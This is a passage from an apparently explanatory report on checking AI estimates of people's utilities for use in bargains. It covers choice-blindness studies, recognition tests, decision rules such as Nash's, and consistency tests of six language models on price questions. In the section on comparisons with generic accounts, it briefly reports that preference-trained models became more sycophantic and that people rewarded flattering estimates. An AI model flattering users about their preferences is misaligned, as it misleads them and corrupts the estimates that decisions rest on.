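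*Depolarizing American voters* (2020) reports a similar contrast. Voters corrected 12% of alterations made by a magic trick on paper, but 41% in a second experiment with a less magical procedure. The paper suggests that people find it easier to believe that a computer malfunctioned than that a paper form changed by itself. Most people know that language models make mistakes, so they may correct a model's estimate more readily than they corrected the Swedish questionnaire. But the Swedes could compare the altered sheet with answers they had just given, whereas Ana never gave the model a number for parking and has no earlier answer to compare with its estimate.

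An online experiment in Argentina used a procedure that resembles an ordinary confirmation screen. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) showed about 2,500 people four of their own political answers, two of which the program had moved just past the midpoint of the scale. Participants were asked how confident they were in each answer and whether they wanted to change it. They let 55% of the altered answers stand, but they were less confident in those answers than in unaltered ones. A confidence question might therefore reveal doubts that a yes-or-no question misses.

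If Ana notices an error and keeps quiet, the researcher records the same "yes" as if she had missed it. But the reason for her "yes" matters when designing a check, because a better question can get her to report an error she has noticed.

We can calculate how much a "yes" should raise our confidence that an estimate is right. The table does this for four detection rates from these experiments, assuming that half of a model's estimates are wrong and that people object to 5% of the correct ones.

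| Share of errors people report | Source of the rate | Share of accepted numbers that are still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | Faces, at the time (Johansson and colleagues) | 48% |
| 22% | Political answers on paper (Hall and colleagues) | 45% |
| 45% | Political answers online (Rieznik and colleagues) | 37% |
| 84% | Photographs, after learning of the swaps (Grassi and colleagues) | 14% |

At the two lowest rates, approval barely changes the odds that a number is right. Objections are much stronger evidence. Even if people report only 22% of errors, about 81% of the numbers they object to are wrong. So it makes sense to act on corrections and give approvals little weight, unless the people approving have shown they can catch errors.

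### Picking the better of two estimates

It is unclear whether people can tell which of two estimates is better, though this might be easier than judging one. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, each participant chose an agent to act for them, either one that would see their past choices or one that would see their written prompt. Among the roughly 195 people for whom one agent predicted better than the other, 56% chose the better one, which was not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing (p = 0.133). With a sample of that size, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 50% to about 63%.

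Most participants (82%) picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so they weren't choosing carelessly. But their expectations were inaccurate, even though they earned 25 cents for each correct guess about an agent's score. Those who picked the prompt agent believed it was better, when on average it was worse for them. Those who picked the agent with past choices were right about which was better, but substantially overestimated the difference.

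This doesn't quite test whether people recognise a good estimate, because they chose before either agent had answered the new questions. They were judging a type of evidence about themselves, not a finished set of predictions. The agents also differed by only three percentage points on average, less than one question in 13, which is hard for anyone to foresee. Still, designers who let people choose between two ways of estimating their utilities can't assume they will pick the more accurate one.

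### Why a high rating needs a comparison

It is hard to find a recent study that asks people to rate or edit both a model's account of their preferences and a wrong or generic one. Without that comparison, a high rating may show only that the account, like a horoscope, would suit almost anyone.

The closest example is the main experiment of Kirk and colleagues. They trained one model on each participant's own ratings of AI replies, collected two years earlier, and another on everyone's ratings pooled together. Then 530 people from 52 countries talked to both models, an unadapted model and one given a written description of the person, without knowing which was which. People preferred both trained models to the other two, but the personalised one was only marginally better than the pooled one. Comparing the personalised model only with the unadapted one would have made personalisation seem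 responsible for a gain that came mostly from learning what people like in general.

Participants in that experiment judged conversations, not descriptions of their preferences, and some of their tastes may have changed in two years. The training also made the models more sycophantic, and people rewarded this in their ratings. People could easily reward flattering estimates of their utilities too. An account that gives Ana a high utility for the playground because she cares about other people's children may please her more than an accurate one.

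General appeal can look like personal fit in automated tests too. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models, which score how good a reply is, pick the reply that suits a particular user. With no information about the user, they did so 70–75% of the time, because what one person wants overlaps with what most people want. A scorer given the user's own criteria was right 98–99% of the time.

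### A blinded recognition test

A test that can tell personal fit from general appeal would show people their own estimate among others, without labels:

1. The researcher pairs people with similar backgrounds, for example Ana with Ben.
2. Each person sees three sets of utilities for the same outcomes, in the same format and in random order. One is their own estimate, one is their partner's, and one is the population average.
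3. Each person picks the set that fits them best.

Similar backgrounds matter because otherwise Ana might recognise her set from an obvious clue, such as a high value for childcare. Pairing also accounts for some sets appealing to everyone. Ana's set is her own estimate in her test and the partner's estimate in Ben's, so its general appeal makes people equally more likely to choose their own set and their partner's. If the estimates contained nothing personal, people would pick their own and their partner's about equally often.

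Here are three possible results with 100 people.

| Own | Partner's | Average | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 33 | 33 | People recognise nothing of themselves in the estimates |
| 30 | 10 | 60 | The estimates contain personal information, but the average fits most people better |
| 60 | 10 | 30 | The estimates contain personal information and fit most people better than the average |

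A researcher who counted only how often people picked their own set would see 30 in the second case, below the 33 expected by chance, and might wrongly conclude that the model had learned nothing about them. The second result is still a failure for a bargain, because most of the parties would rather have the average represent them.

A good group result doesn't show that any one person's estimate is right. Ana has a one in three chance of picking her own set by luck. If she takes the test four times, with a different group of outcomes and a new partner each time, the chance of picking her own set every time by luck falls to 1 in 81.

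#### Planting errors

The second half of the test measures whether people catch mistakes. The researcher changes a few numbers in Ana's own estimate, tells her that some are deliberately wrong, and asks her to mark them. The warning is important because, according to Johansson and colleagues, most of their participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if the task had been to detect them.

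The researcher then compares how often people mark planted errors with how often they mark unaltered numbers, much as Grassi and colleagues did with photographs. Someone who marks half of everything will catch half of the planted errors without knowing anything about her own preferences. But someone may be right to mark an unaltered number, because the model's number may be wrong. To tell correct objections from guesses, the researcher can also plant errors in a copy of Ana's own answers. If she misses those, her approval of the model's numbers is very weak evidence that they are right.

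Some of the planted errors should be ones that would change the bargain but not Ana's ranking, such as lowering her playground from 6 to 2. There is little evidence on whether people notice changes like this. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014), 88 people detected 41% of 264 altered sympathy ratings. They detected 16 (37%) of the 43 alterations that didn't move a rating to the other half of the scale. That is close to the overall rate, but the sample is too small to show whether changes of degree are harder to notice than reversals.

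The researcher should record any utilities the bargain will use before planting errors, and reveal every error at the end, because accepting a false account may change what people want. In the Swedish election experiment, participants with altered answers moved their voting intention towards the false total by an average of 16 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, compared with 2 for the control group. Rieznik and colleagues found no such shift online, where 5% changed their intended vote after seeing altered answers and 3.9% did so without them. The risk may depend on the setting, but revealing the errors takes almost no effort.

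#### Numbers or implied choices

The meaning of a pass depends on what people see. If they see numbers, a pass mostly shows that the model got the order roughly right. A 6 means nothing to Ana on its own, and she may pick her set just because no other set ranks the garden first. A failure could mean that the estimate is wrong or that she can't interpret a list of utilities.

The alternative is to show people the choices that the numbers imply. If Ana's utilities are 0 for an empty plot, 6 for a playground and 9 for a garden, she should prefer a certain playground to a coin toss between a garden and an empty plot, because the coin toss is worth 4.5 on average. If the playground were worth 2, she should prefer the coin toss. Most people can judge a choice like this more easily than they can judge whether 6 is the right number. The choices shown should be ones for which the three sets of utilities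 imply different preferences, since a choice that nearly everyone would make can't help Ana recognise her own set.

If Ana accepts the statement about the playground, she confirms only that the playground is worth more than 4.5 to her, so an estimate of 5 or 8 would also have passed. She may also go along with the model's answer because it is already on the screen. It is safer to have her choose before she sees the model's answer, but the check then becomes a holdout test, with questions chosen to distinguish her from other people.

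## Why does a correct ranking not show that the intensities are right?

Most of the checks described so far test whether a model correctly predicts which option a person prefers. Many different sets of utilities produce the same preferences, so a model can get every answer right and still supply the wrong utilities to a bargain, however many such questions it is asked.

### The proof, and what it does to a bargain

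Take any utility function u and any increasing function f, meaning that f(a) is larger than f(b) whenever a is larger than b. Applying f to all of Ana's utilities gives a new utility function:

v(outcome) = f(u(outcome))

If Ana prefers a garden to a playground, u(garden) is larger than u(playground), so v(garden) is larger than v(playground). If she is indifferent, the two outcomes have the same u and therefore the same v. So u and v give the same ranking. When nothing is uncertain, Ana takes the highest-ranked option on offer, so u and v also predict the same choice from every menu.

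Squaring, for example, turns utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.3 into 1, 0.81 and 0.09. The best outcome goes from about three times as good as the worst to about eleven times as good, but every riskless choice stays the same. *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2007) describes how this point led economists after Vilfredo Pareto to treat utility as purely ordinal. Ordinal utility works well for explaining prices and purchases, but bargaining requires more than a ranking.

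Suppose Ana and Ben must also agree on one of three plans, X, Y and Z, for a spare basement room. If they don't agree, the room stays locked, which is worth 0 to both.

| Plan | Ana, true | Ben, true | Product | Ana, imputed | Ben, imputed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Y | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Z | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |

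Under the imputed utilities, Ana still prefers X to Y to Z, and Ben still prefers Z to Y to X. But the Nash choice moves from Y, which both like nearly as much as their favourite, to X, Ben's least favourite. His true gain falls from 0.8 to 0.3, while Ana's rises only from 0.9 to 1.

If we know only the two rankings, the Nash choice could be any plan that, compared with each alternative, is preferred by at least one of the two people. We can keep both rankings but give each person a utility above 0.9, with a maximum of 1, for that plan and everything they like at least as much, and a utility below 0.1 for everything they like less. The plan's product is then above 0.81. Every other plan is worse for at least one person, so its product is below 0.1.

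Some common scoring methods discard the spacing between utilities. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a protocol that compares the values language models profess with those they act on. It rates 16 values by how often they win in the model's choices across 3,000 dilemmas, then converts the ratings to ranks before comparing them. That is fine for comparing orders, but the same method would give the imputed utilities above a perfect score.

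High accuracy on held-out choices doesn't show that the intensities are right either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to the choices that seven language models made between pairs of outcomes, and these predicted held-out choices with 94% accuracy on average. Each model was then told that if its essay, translation or other text won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked either high or low. Blind judges preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect better writing, since plain instructions to make an effort improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. These are the models' own preferences rather than estimates of a person's, and a model might value an outcome without working harder for it. Still, the accurate predictions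 were no evidence that the gaps between fitted utilities measured a strength of preference that mattered beyond the choices themselves.

### What each decision rule needs

How much the spacing matters depends on how the collective decision uses the utilities. The table covers six kinds of decision rule, in versions that work for a short list of options. With the true utilities, every rule except the ranking rule picks Y. The last two columns show what each rule picks with the imputed utilities and with the true utilities after Ben's are multiplied by ten.

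| Rule | How it chooses | What must be validated | Imputed utilities | Ben's true utilities × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking rules, such as 2, 1 and 0 points for each rank | Uses only each person's order | Each person's order | Three-way tie | Three-way tie |
| Nash | Largest product of gains over the disagreement point | The ratios between each person's own gains | X | Y |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Divides each person's gain by the largest gain open to them, then picks the option where the smaller share is largest | The same ratios, and especially each person's best option | X | Y |
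| Sum | Largest total | Each person's spacing, and the size of one person's units against the other's | X | Z |
| Range-normalised sum | Sets each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1, then adds | Each person's spacing, and especially their best and worst options | X and Z tie | Y |
| Equal gains | Picks the option where the smaller gain is largest | Which person gains less from each option, and how those smaller gains compare | X | X |

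Multiplying Ben's utilities by ten changes none of his preferences, and the Nash choice stays the same, as it did for the empty plot. But the sums for X, Y and Z go from 1.3, 1.7 and 1.3 to 4, 8.9 and 10.3, so the choice by simple sum moves from Y to Z, Ben's favourite. The equal-gains choice moves the other way, to X, because Ana now has the smaller gain in every plan. Such an error in Ben's scale would therefore help him under the simple sum and hurt him under equal gains.

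An error about a plan that has no chance of winning can change the result under the two rules that rescale each person's utilities, but not under Nash's rule. Suppose the model wrongly adds a fourth plan with a utility of 3 for Ana and 0.01 for Ben. Its Nash product is 0.03, so it can't win and Y stays the choice. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, though, each existing plan's share of Ana's best option falls to a third of what it was. Y's smaller share drops from 0.8 to 0.3, which ties it with X.

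Ranking rules are unaffected by errors of intensity, but they also ignore correct intensities. A rule that goes down both lists until it reaches a plan that appears on both would pick Y here whether or not the imputed intensities were right. If they were right, Y would be a poor compromise, because neither person would like it much more than their least favourite plan.

The choice of rule often matters even when the utilities are exactly right. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) generated random scenarios with three groups and three health proposals, and the sum and the Nash product favoured different proposals in about 17% of them. People who saw cases where the two differed, with charts of what each group would gain, strongly preferred the proposal with the higher Nash product as the best compromise. That is some reason to use Nash's rule, and so to care about the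 ratios it depends on.

### Why choice frequencies do not settle it

People don't always choose the same way, and the frequencies might seem to reveal intensity. If Ana picks the garden over the playground 95 times in 100, but parking over an empty plot only 60 times, the garden seems to win by a wider margin. Most fitting methods rely on this idea. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that a language model choosing between labelled options follows the formula that economists have long used for people:

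P(A) / P(B) = exp( (u(A) − u(B)) / τ )

Suppose Ana picks A over B 73% of the time, or odds of 2.7 to 1. Under a logit choice rule, the log of those odds, which is 1, equals her utility gap divided by the noise level in her choices. A gap of 1 with a noise level of 1 fits that result, and so does a gap of 10 with a noise level of 10. Researchers can set an AI model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, but they can't set Ana's noise level. They have to assume one to infer her utility gaps from how often she picks each option. If the noise is close to zero, she almost always picks the option she prefers, and her choices show only her ranking.

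If the noise were the same in all of Ana's choices, a wrong assumption about it would multiply all her utilities by the same number. This wouldn't change which option Nash's rule picks, but it could change which option has the highest sum of utilities. For example, if Ben answers in a hurry and his noise level is twice Ana's, fitting both with the same noise level will make his utilities half as large as they should be relative to hers.

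Nash's rule becomes unreliable when the noise differs between one person's choices, for example because some comparisons are harder to think about. Suppose Ana's utility gap is 1 for both a simple pair of plans and a complicated pair, but her noise level is 1 for the simple pair and 3 for the complicated one. She will pick the better plan 73% of the time in the simple pair and 58% in the complicated one. A fit that assumes equal noise will estimate the second gap to be a third the size of the first.

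Choice frequencies are also a poor measure of large gaps, because they can't go above 100%. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares an answer that fixes an obvious spelling error with one that corrects dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the improved answer in both cases, so the standard fitting method would treat the two improvements as equally important. Gains over the disagreement point often have the same problem. If Ana would never choose a locked room over any of the plans, her choices between each plan and the locked room can't show whether Y is worth a third of X or nine tenths of it, and Nash's rule depends on that ratio.

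Mixed answers may also come from several firm preferences rather than a single noisy one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues this for language models. The models compared jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives, in both orders and in several wordings. The participant torn between the two kidney patients may be a human example.

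#### When the model is unsure about the person

If the frequencies come from a model answering on Ana's behalf, they also reflect the model's uncertainty about her. Suppose Ana's interview never touched on the basement, and 60% of people like her prefer X to Y, all of them strongly. A sensible model might pick X 60% of the time. In the formula that Kobalczyk and colleagues use, a 60% chance implies a utility gap of only about a third of the noise level. The fitting step therefore turns a strong preference that the model couldn't identify into a weak one.

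In the extreme case, a model with no information about Ana picks each plan in a pair half the time and gives her the same utility for all three plans. Only Ben's utilities then affect which plan has the highest product, so Ana has no influence and the Nash choice is Z, Ben's favourite.

The model's intensities can also shift for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. The models ranked the investments consistently. But moving an option elsewhere in the menu could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two.

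These shifts rarely show up in the choices. If the gap divided by τ grows from 3 to 4, the chance of picking the better option goes from 95% to 98%, which almost nobody would notice. But a shift of the same size near indifference, from −0.5 to 0.5, changes which option is usually chosen. Buchanan and Foster measured the models' own attitudes to risk, not their estimates of a person's, but utilities fitted to a model's probabilities could well be distorted in the same way.

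### Questions that do depend on the spacing

A question tests intensity if the person has to compare one difference in utility with another to answer it. The table shows four kinds of such questions, with the answers that Ana's true and imputed utilities imply.

| Check | Question for Ana | If the true utilities are right | If the imputed ones are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Y for certain, or a 60% chance of X and otherwise no agreement? | Y | The lottery |
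| Money | If you would pay at most 1,000 dollars for X, what is the most you would pay for Y? | 900 dollars | 350 dollars |
| Comparison of differences | Which is the bigger improvement, from no agreement to Y or from Y to X? | From no agreement to Y | From Y to X |
| Fixed budget | Divide 100 points among X, Y and Z in proportion to their value to you | 45, 41, 14 | 61, 21, 18 |

Under expected utility theory, the lottery is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 to Ana. She takes Y if it is worth 0.9 to her, and the lottery if Y is worth 0.35. Any chance of X between 35% and 90% would separate the two estimates, but at 20% she would take Y in either case. If she chose Y over lotteries with a 50%, then 75%, then 87.5% chance of X, those three answers would show that Y is worth at least 0.875 to her.

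The bad result in the lottery should be the disagreement point. Suppose the researcher instead offered Ana a choice between Y for certain and a lottery between X and Z, her least favourite plan. She would be indifferent at an 86% chance of X, since 0.9 is 86% of the way from 0.3 to 1. To find her gains over the disagreement point, the researcher would still have to ask how Z compares with no agreement.

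Dollar amounts measure the intensity of Ana's preferences directly if each dollar is worth the same to her as the last. A payment scheme can give her a reason to answer truthfully, but it can't make each dollar worth the same to her. If giving up the thousandth dollar hurts her more than giving up the first, 900 and 1,000 dollars understate how much better X is. Her dollar answers also need to be consistent with one another.

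Comparing differences requires neither money nor risk, so it suits a peace clause. Abdellaoui and colleagues credit Franz Alt with showing in 1936 that such judgements are enough, in principle, to derive cardinal utility. For example, someone might say that going from 0 to 10 dollars is a bigger improvement than going from 100 to 110. The weakness of these judgements is that they involve no choices, so there is no behaviour to confirm them, and most economists dismissed them for that reason.

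If every point added the same amount to a plan's chance of being chosen, Ana would do best to put her whole budget of 100 on X. One way to avoid this is to require more points for each additional vote, so that n votes for a plan take n² points. If each vote then adds equally to the plan's chance, she does best to give each plan votes in proportion to her gain from it, or about 7.3 votes for X, 6.5 for Y and 2.2 for Z.

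A researcher can hide the answers to these questions from the model and score its predictions as in any other holdout test, with the same baselines and a retest. A useful extra baseline keeps the person's ranking and spaces the utilities evenly, so Ana gets 1, 0.67 and 0.33 and Ben gets the reverse. If a model can't predict lottery choices better than this baseline, it has added nothing to the ranking. In the example, even spacing gives products of 0.33, 0.44 and 0.33, so the choice is Y, which is a better result than the imputed utilities give.

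### Do lotteries measure how much people care, or how cautious they are?

Suppose Ana feels that Y would give her 60% of the improvement that X would, but she dislikes gambling and prefers Y for certain to any lottery with less than an 80% chance of X. The lottery check then puts Y at 0.8 instead of 0.6. Daniel Ellsberg raised this problem in 1954, when he distinguished the older idea of measurable utility, a quantity of satisfaction, from the newer one defined by choices between lotteries. Dietrich (2022) argues in *Welfare vs. Utility* that economists' usual practice of measuring welfare by lottery-based utility is hard to justify, and that natural assumptions lead to a different measure of welfare's intensity.

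How much this matters depends partly on what the bargain is for. John Nash stated his theory in terms of lottery-based utilities, so for someone who follows it strictly, Ana's utilities should reflect her caution. But someone who wants the agreement to reflect how much people care about each outcome has reason to object, since Ana's dislike of gambling doesn't show how much she cares about the basement.

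Abdellaoui and colleagues reply that the two quantities may be more similar than they seem, because people's caution comes partly from misjudging probabilities. They tested this on 47 economics students in France, using sums in francs.

1. For the choice-based measure, they offered two lotteries, each with a one-third chance of a main prize. One had a main prize of 5,000 francs and a consolation prize of 2,000. The other had a consolation prize of only 1,000, and the students decided how large its main prize had to be to make up for this. The average was 8,048. The researchers then repeated the question starting from each student's own answer, and after six steps the average had reached 26,810.
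2. Every step makes up for the same 1,000 francs at the same probabilities. The steps are therefore equal in utility, even if the student distorts the probabilities.
3. For the measure without choices, the students named the amount that would be as big an improvement on their first answer as that answer was on 5,000, and so on. After the same number of steps, the average was 30,161.

The averages did not differ significantly at any step. The second method gave a higher average at every step, so there may be a small difference that the study could not detect.

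A further test with 34 of the students showed where ordinary lottery questions give wrong utilities. On average, the students valued a two-thirds chance of their top amount, and otherwise 5,000 francs, at 13,329 francs for certain. Expected utility theory therefore gives 13,329 francs a utility of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the average steps from the choice-based method give it only about 0.45. Earlier research had found that people treat a two-thirds chance as if it were about 51%. Correcting for this lowers the lottery-based utility to 0.51, and all the methods then agree statistically. People treat a one-third chance about correctly on average, so the lottery questions that used it needed no correction.

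*Resolving inconsistencies in utility measurement under risk* (2007) also used five methods to examine inconsistencies among measures that assume expected utility. Together, these results suggest caution in interpreting Ana's lottery. If a two-thirds chance counts as 51%, a 60% chance counts as no more than that. So if she turns the lottery down, Y is probably worth more than about half of X, not more than 0.6 of it. The question can still distinguish a value of 0.9 from 0.35, but it can't reliably distinguish 0.65 from 0.55.

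The reply is only partly convincing for a bargain between individuals. It rests on group averages, and the researchers report that their analyses of individuals gave no significant results. The money was hypothetical, because the amounts had to be large enough for utility to matter, and nobody tested outcomes like a peace clause. The correction also assumes that Ana distorts probabilities as much as the average person. Asking her about both lotteries and differences would take little effort. If the answers imply similar utilities, neither caution nor careless introspection is likely to explain both sets of answers. If they don't, the estimate should be a range.

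### The right direction at the wrong price

The life-story study by Abdel Haq and colleagues tests direction and intensity on the same choices. Americans and GPT-5.4 chose between pairs of lives, and the researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each detail of a life carried, such as income or age at death. Dividing the weight on longevity by the weight on income gives the value of a longer life in terms of income. The ratio also avoids part of the noise problem. If a fifth of all answers were random, every weight would shrink by a fifth and the ratio would stay the same.

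The model either answered directly with a single token or reasoned before answering. The last two rows, calculated from the published weights, give the model's valuation relative to people's.

| | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of pairs where the model picks the majority's preference | 86% | 92% |
| Correlation with a random person's choice | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Value of a longer life, in terms of income | 45% higher | 127% higher |
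| Value placed on hardship at work, in terms of income | 31% lower | 75% higher |

Reasoning made the model better at predicting which life people would choose but worse at estimating what they would trade for it. A researcher who picked between the two versions by their accuracy on choices would have picked the one that estimated trade-offs less accurately. The evidence is not overwhelming, since the estimates are imprecise and only the 127% estimate differs significantly from people's own valuation. But the same pattern appears across the 28 whole stories, where the model's valuations account for 84% of the variation in people's when it answers directly and 58% after it reasons. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning may focus the model on the most striking features of a story, which helps it predict the choice but not weigh income against years of life.

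The model agreed with people more than two people agreed with each other (the correlation between two people's choices was 0.22). Its answers are steadier and follow the majority, so this doesn't mean that it understands a person better than another person does. The study is strong evidence that a current model can come close to a population's trade-offs, at least when it answers directly, but it is no evidence about Ana's. Telling the model a respondent's age, gender and family situation did not meaningfully improve its estimates, even when it also had the respondent's answers to eight questions about attitudes to matters such as risk, work and longevity.

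### Intensity in the training of models

Whitfill and Slocum make a similar argument about training. Companies usually train language models on comparisons in which people mark one of two replies as better. Suppose one candidate model gives better medical answers and another has better spelling. Two developers might agree on which reply is better for every prompt but disagree about whether medicine or spelling matters more. They would produce identical comparison data, so any training method that uses only those comparisons must choose the same model for both, and at least one developer gets the wrong model. Collecting more comparisons would not help. The prompts here correspond to the people in the basement example.

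One way to measure intensity is to ask people how much they would pay for the better reply. One study did this for over 25,000 pairs of replies, and raters reported that it took roughly 6–10% longer than marking the winner. In one experiment, raters gave both kinds of feedback on three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. The method that used the amounts picked the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for the method that used only the winners. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the one that used the amounts was right 92% of the time.

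A score based on direction can hide a difference in intensity. In another experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the payments and another on the winners alone, then tested both on new pairs. The two models favoured the better reply almost equally often, 51.6% and 51.1% of the time. When each pair was weighted by what people would pay, the gap widened, with scores of 56.7% and 52.8%. Anyone validating imputed utilities could report accuracy both ways, with all choices counted equally and with each choice weighted by how much the person said it mattered.

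The payments in this study were hypothetical, and the theory assumes that a dollar has constant value, so the figures have the weaknesses of any stated price. The researchers also divided each rater's figures by that rater's standard deviation to put all raters on the same scale. If one rater cared more about everything than another, this step would have erased the difference.

### No test of one person can compare two people

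Suppose Ben's true utilities for the three plans are ten times as large as a model's estimate. He would still make the same choices between plans, because multiplying by ten preserves the ranking. He would also accept the same lotteries, since every lottery and every certain plan would be worth ten times as much to him. He would rank the differences between plans the same way and divide 100 points the same way. Ben's answers about his own trade-offs therefore can't show whether he cares ten times as much as Ana. Even if a model passed every test in this section perfectly for both people, its claims about who gains more would not be validated.

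Measuring preferences in dollars does not make their intensities comparable between people, even though everyone uses the same dollars. If Ben would pay 900 dollars for a plan and Ana 300, Ben may not gain three times as much, because he may be richer and give up dollars more easily. Using another common unit, such as a year of healthy life, requires a similar assumption, that the year is worth the same to both.

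Normalisation doesn't show that the intensities are right either. Setting everyone's worst option to 0 and best to 1, dividing by the standard deviation, and giving everyone the same number of points all treat people as if their overall stakes were equal. That may be a fair way to decide, just as one vote per person is fair even if some voters care more than others. But it is a choice about fairness, so validation can only check that the designers applied it correctly. If a researcher asked outsiders who gains more from a plan, their agreement would be evidence of a shared judgement, but that judgement could be biased.

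This is an argument for Nash's rule, which needs only the ratios between each person's own gains. Moore and colleagues note that summing utilities requires comparisons between groups, which are hard to justify in advance. The drawback of Nash's rule is that real differences in stakes between people have no effect. If the basement were Ben's only possible home and Ana merely wanted somewhere to keep her bicycle, most people would say his needs should count for more, but Nash's rule would reflect this only through the ratios between his own gains. Anyone who thinks larger stakes should count for more has to defend an interpersonal comparison on moral grounds, because the model's accuracy can't justify it.

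## Do the numbers agree with one another and across ways of asking?

Estimates can contradict each other even when nobody knows which one is right. If a model estimates that Ana gains 6 points from a playground and 9 from a garden, swapping the playground for the garden must be worth 3 points. If the same model estimates the swap at 7 points when asked directly, at least one of the three numbers is wrong. A researcher can detect this error without interviewing Ana or offering her a lottery. Consistency tests therefore work even for outcomes that nobody can deliver, such as a peace clause, and a researcher can repeat them thousands of times for the price of the model calls.

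### Two tests of dollar answers

Ford and colleagues built such tests from the two price questions described earlier, about the highest price for one item and the price change that makes two offers equally good. They assume an offer is worth its surplus, the value of the item minus its price. Let U(x) and U(y) be the values of items x and y, and p and q their prices.

The answer to the first question, v, is the price at which buying the item is no better than not buying it:

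U(x) − v = 0, so v = U(x)

The answer to the second question, r, is the amount that makes the offers equally good when added to q:

U(y) − (q + r) = U(x) − p, so r = [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

So r is the difference between the two surpluses. Two tests follow from this.

The chain test puts a third offer between the other two. The change in surplus from the first offer to the middle one, plus the change from the middle one to the last, must equal the direct answer for the whole move, because the middle surplus cancels. If the model's answers for the two steps are 25 and 5 dollars, its direct answer should be 30. The same holds for any number of steps.

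The separate-values test compares the model's values for individual options with its direct comparison of them. Suppose the model estimates that a person values one flight at $300 and another at $350, and the flights sell for $220 and $260. The surpluses are $80 and $90, so the second flight could cost $10 more before the person was indifferent. If the model answers $40 when asked for that amount directly, the gap is $30, or 12.5% of the average price.

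A gap of that size could matter in a Nash bargain. If buying nothing is the disagreement point, the separate values give gains of 80 and 90, a ratio of about 1.1. Adding the direct answer to the first flight's gain gives 80 and 120, a ratio of 1.5. The test can't show which ratio is better, since the 300, the 350 or the 40 could be wrong.

### How six models did

Ford and colleagues wrote three short descriptions of preferences for each of three kinds of purchase: flights, apartments and hotel rooms. One described a traveller who mainly wanted a low fare. The researchers asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, starting a new conversation every time. They then compared the average answers, so a single odd reply would not count as a contradiction.

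For each of the nine combinations of purchase and description, they searched for the item values that came closest to reproducing all the answers, then tested whether the remaining error was larger than random variation would produce. It was larger in all nine combinations for five models, and in four for Qwen 3.6 27B. Each item could take any value, so an overly simple utility formula does not explain these failures.

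The table shows how often each model failed the two local tests. In a reversal, the separate values clearly favoured one offer and the direct answer clearly favoured the other. The last two columns show the typical error left after fitting the best possible values, as a share of the average price.

| Model | Chain test failed | Separate-values test failed | Preferred offer reversed | Error, flights | Error, hotels |
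|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% | 4.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% | 2.1% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% | 4.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% | 5.0% | 44.9% |

Qwen failed least often but had the largest errors on flights and hotels, probably because its answers varied more from call to call. A gap counts as a failure only if it is too large to be random variation, so unsteady answers can hide real contradictions. Gemini, by contrast, failed in every flight group even though its typical error was under 8 dollars. The size of the errors matters as well as the number of failures when choosing a model on this evidence.

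The errors on hotels were much larger for every model. Each hotel offer combined a rating of 0.5, 2.8 or 5 stars with a price of 100, 550 or 1,000 dollars, so some would be bizarre, like a half-star room for 1,000 dollars. That may have contributed to the larger errors, though the three sets of questions differed in other ways.

Splitting a change into more steps made the chain test harder to pass. In a side experiment with only four chains, the average gap for Claude Opus 4.8 grew from 5.7% of the price with two steps to 17.1% with 16. For GPT-OSS 120B it grew from 8.3% to 36.2%. Negotiators often change a draft one amendment at a time, so a system that added up a model's value for each amendment could end up far from the value the model gives the whole change.

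#### A sensible person can fail too

A reasonable answer can fail the separate-values test. Suppose Ben can afford at most 2,500 dollars a month in rent, and would pay all of it for either of two apartments if the alternative were having no home. The apartments cost 1,400 and 1,600 dollars. He likes the second one much more and would still choose it over the first at any rent up to 2,100, so his direct answer is 500. But his budget caps his highest price at 2,500 for both, which gives surpluses of 1,100 and 900 and implies an answer of −200. The two methods therefore favour different apartments.

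Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules out binding budgets and wealth effects. A failure therefore shows only that no single dollar utility fits the answers, not that the model misunderstood the person. This is still a serious problem for any system that fits a single dollar utility and acts on it.

### Should more be worth more?

Another kind of test changes the outcome, or the person's circumstances, and checks whether the value moves in the direction economic theory predicts. Alexander and Kling did this with a published survey in which households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins voted on policies that would improve water quality in return for an annual tax over five years. They told each of six models that it was advising a four-person household with a given income, and required each answer to end in yes or no. They combined nine policies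 with ten tax levels from 20 to 3,000 dollars and three incomes, and asked each question ten times.

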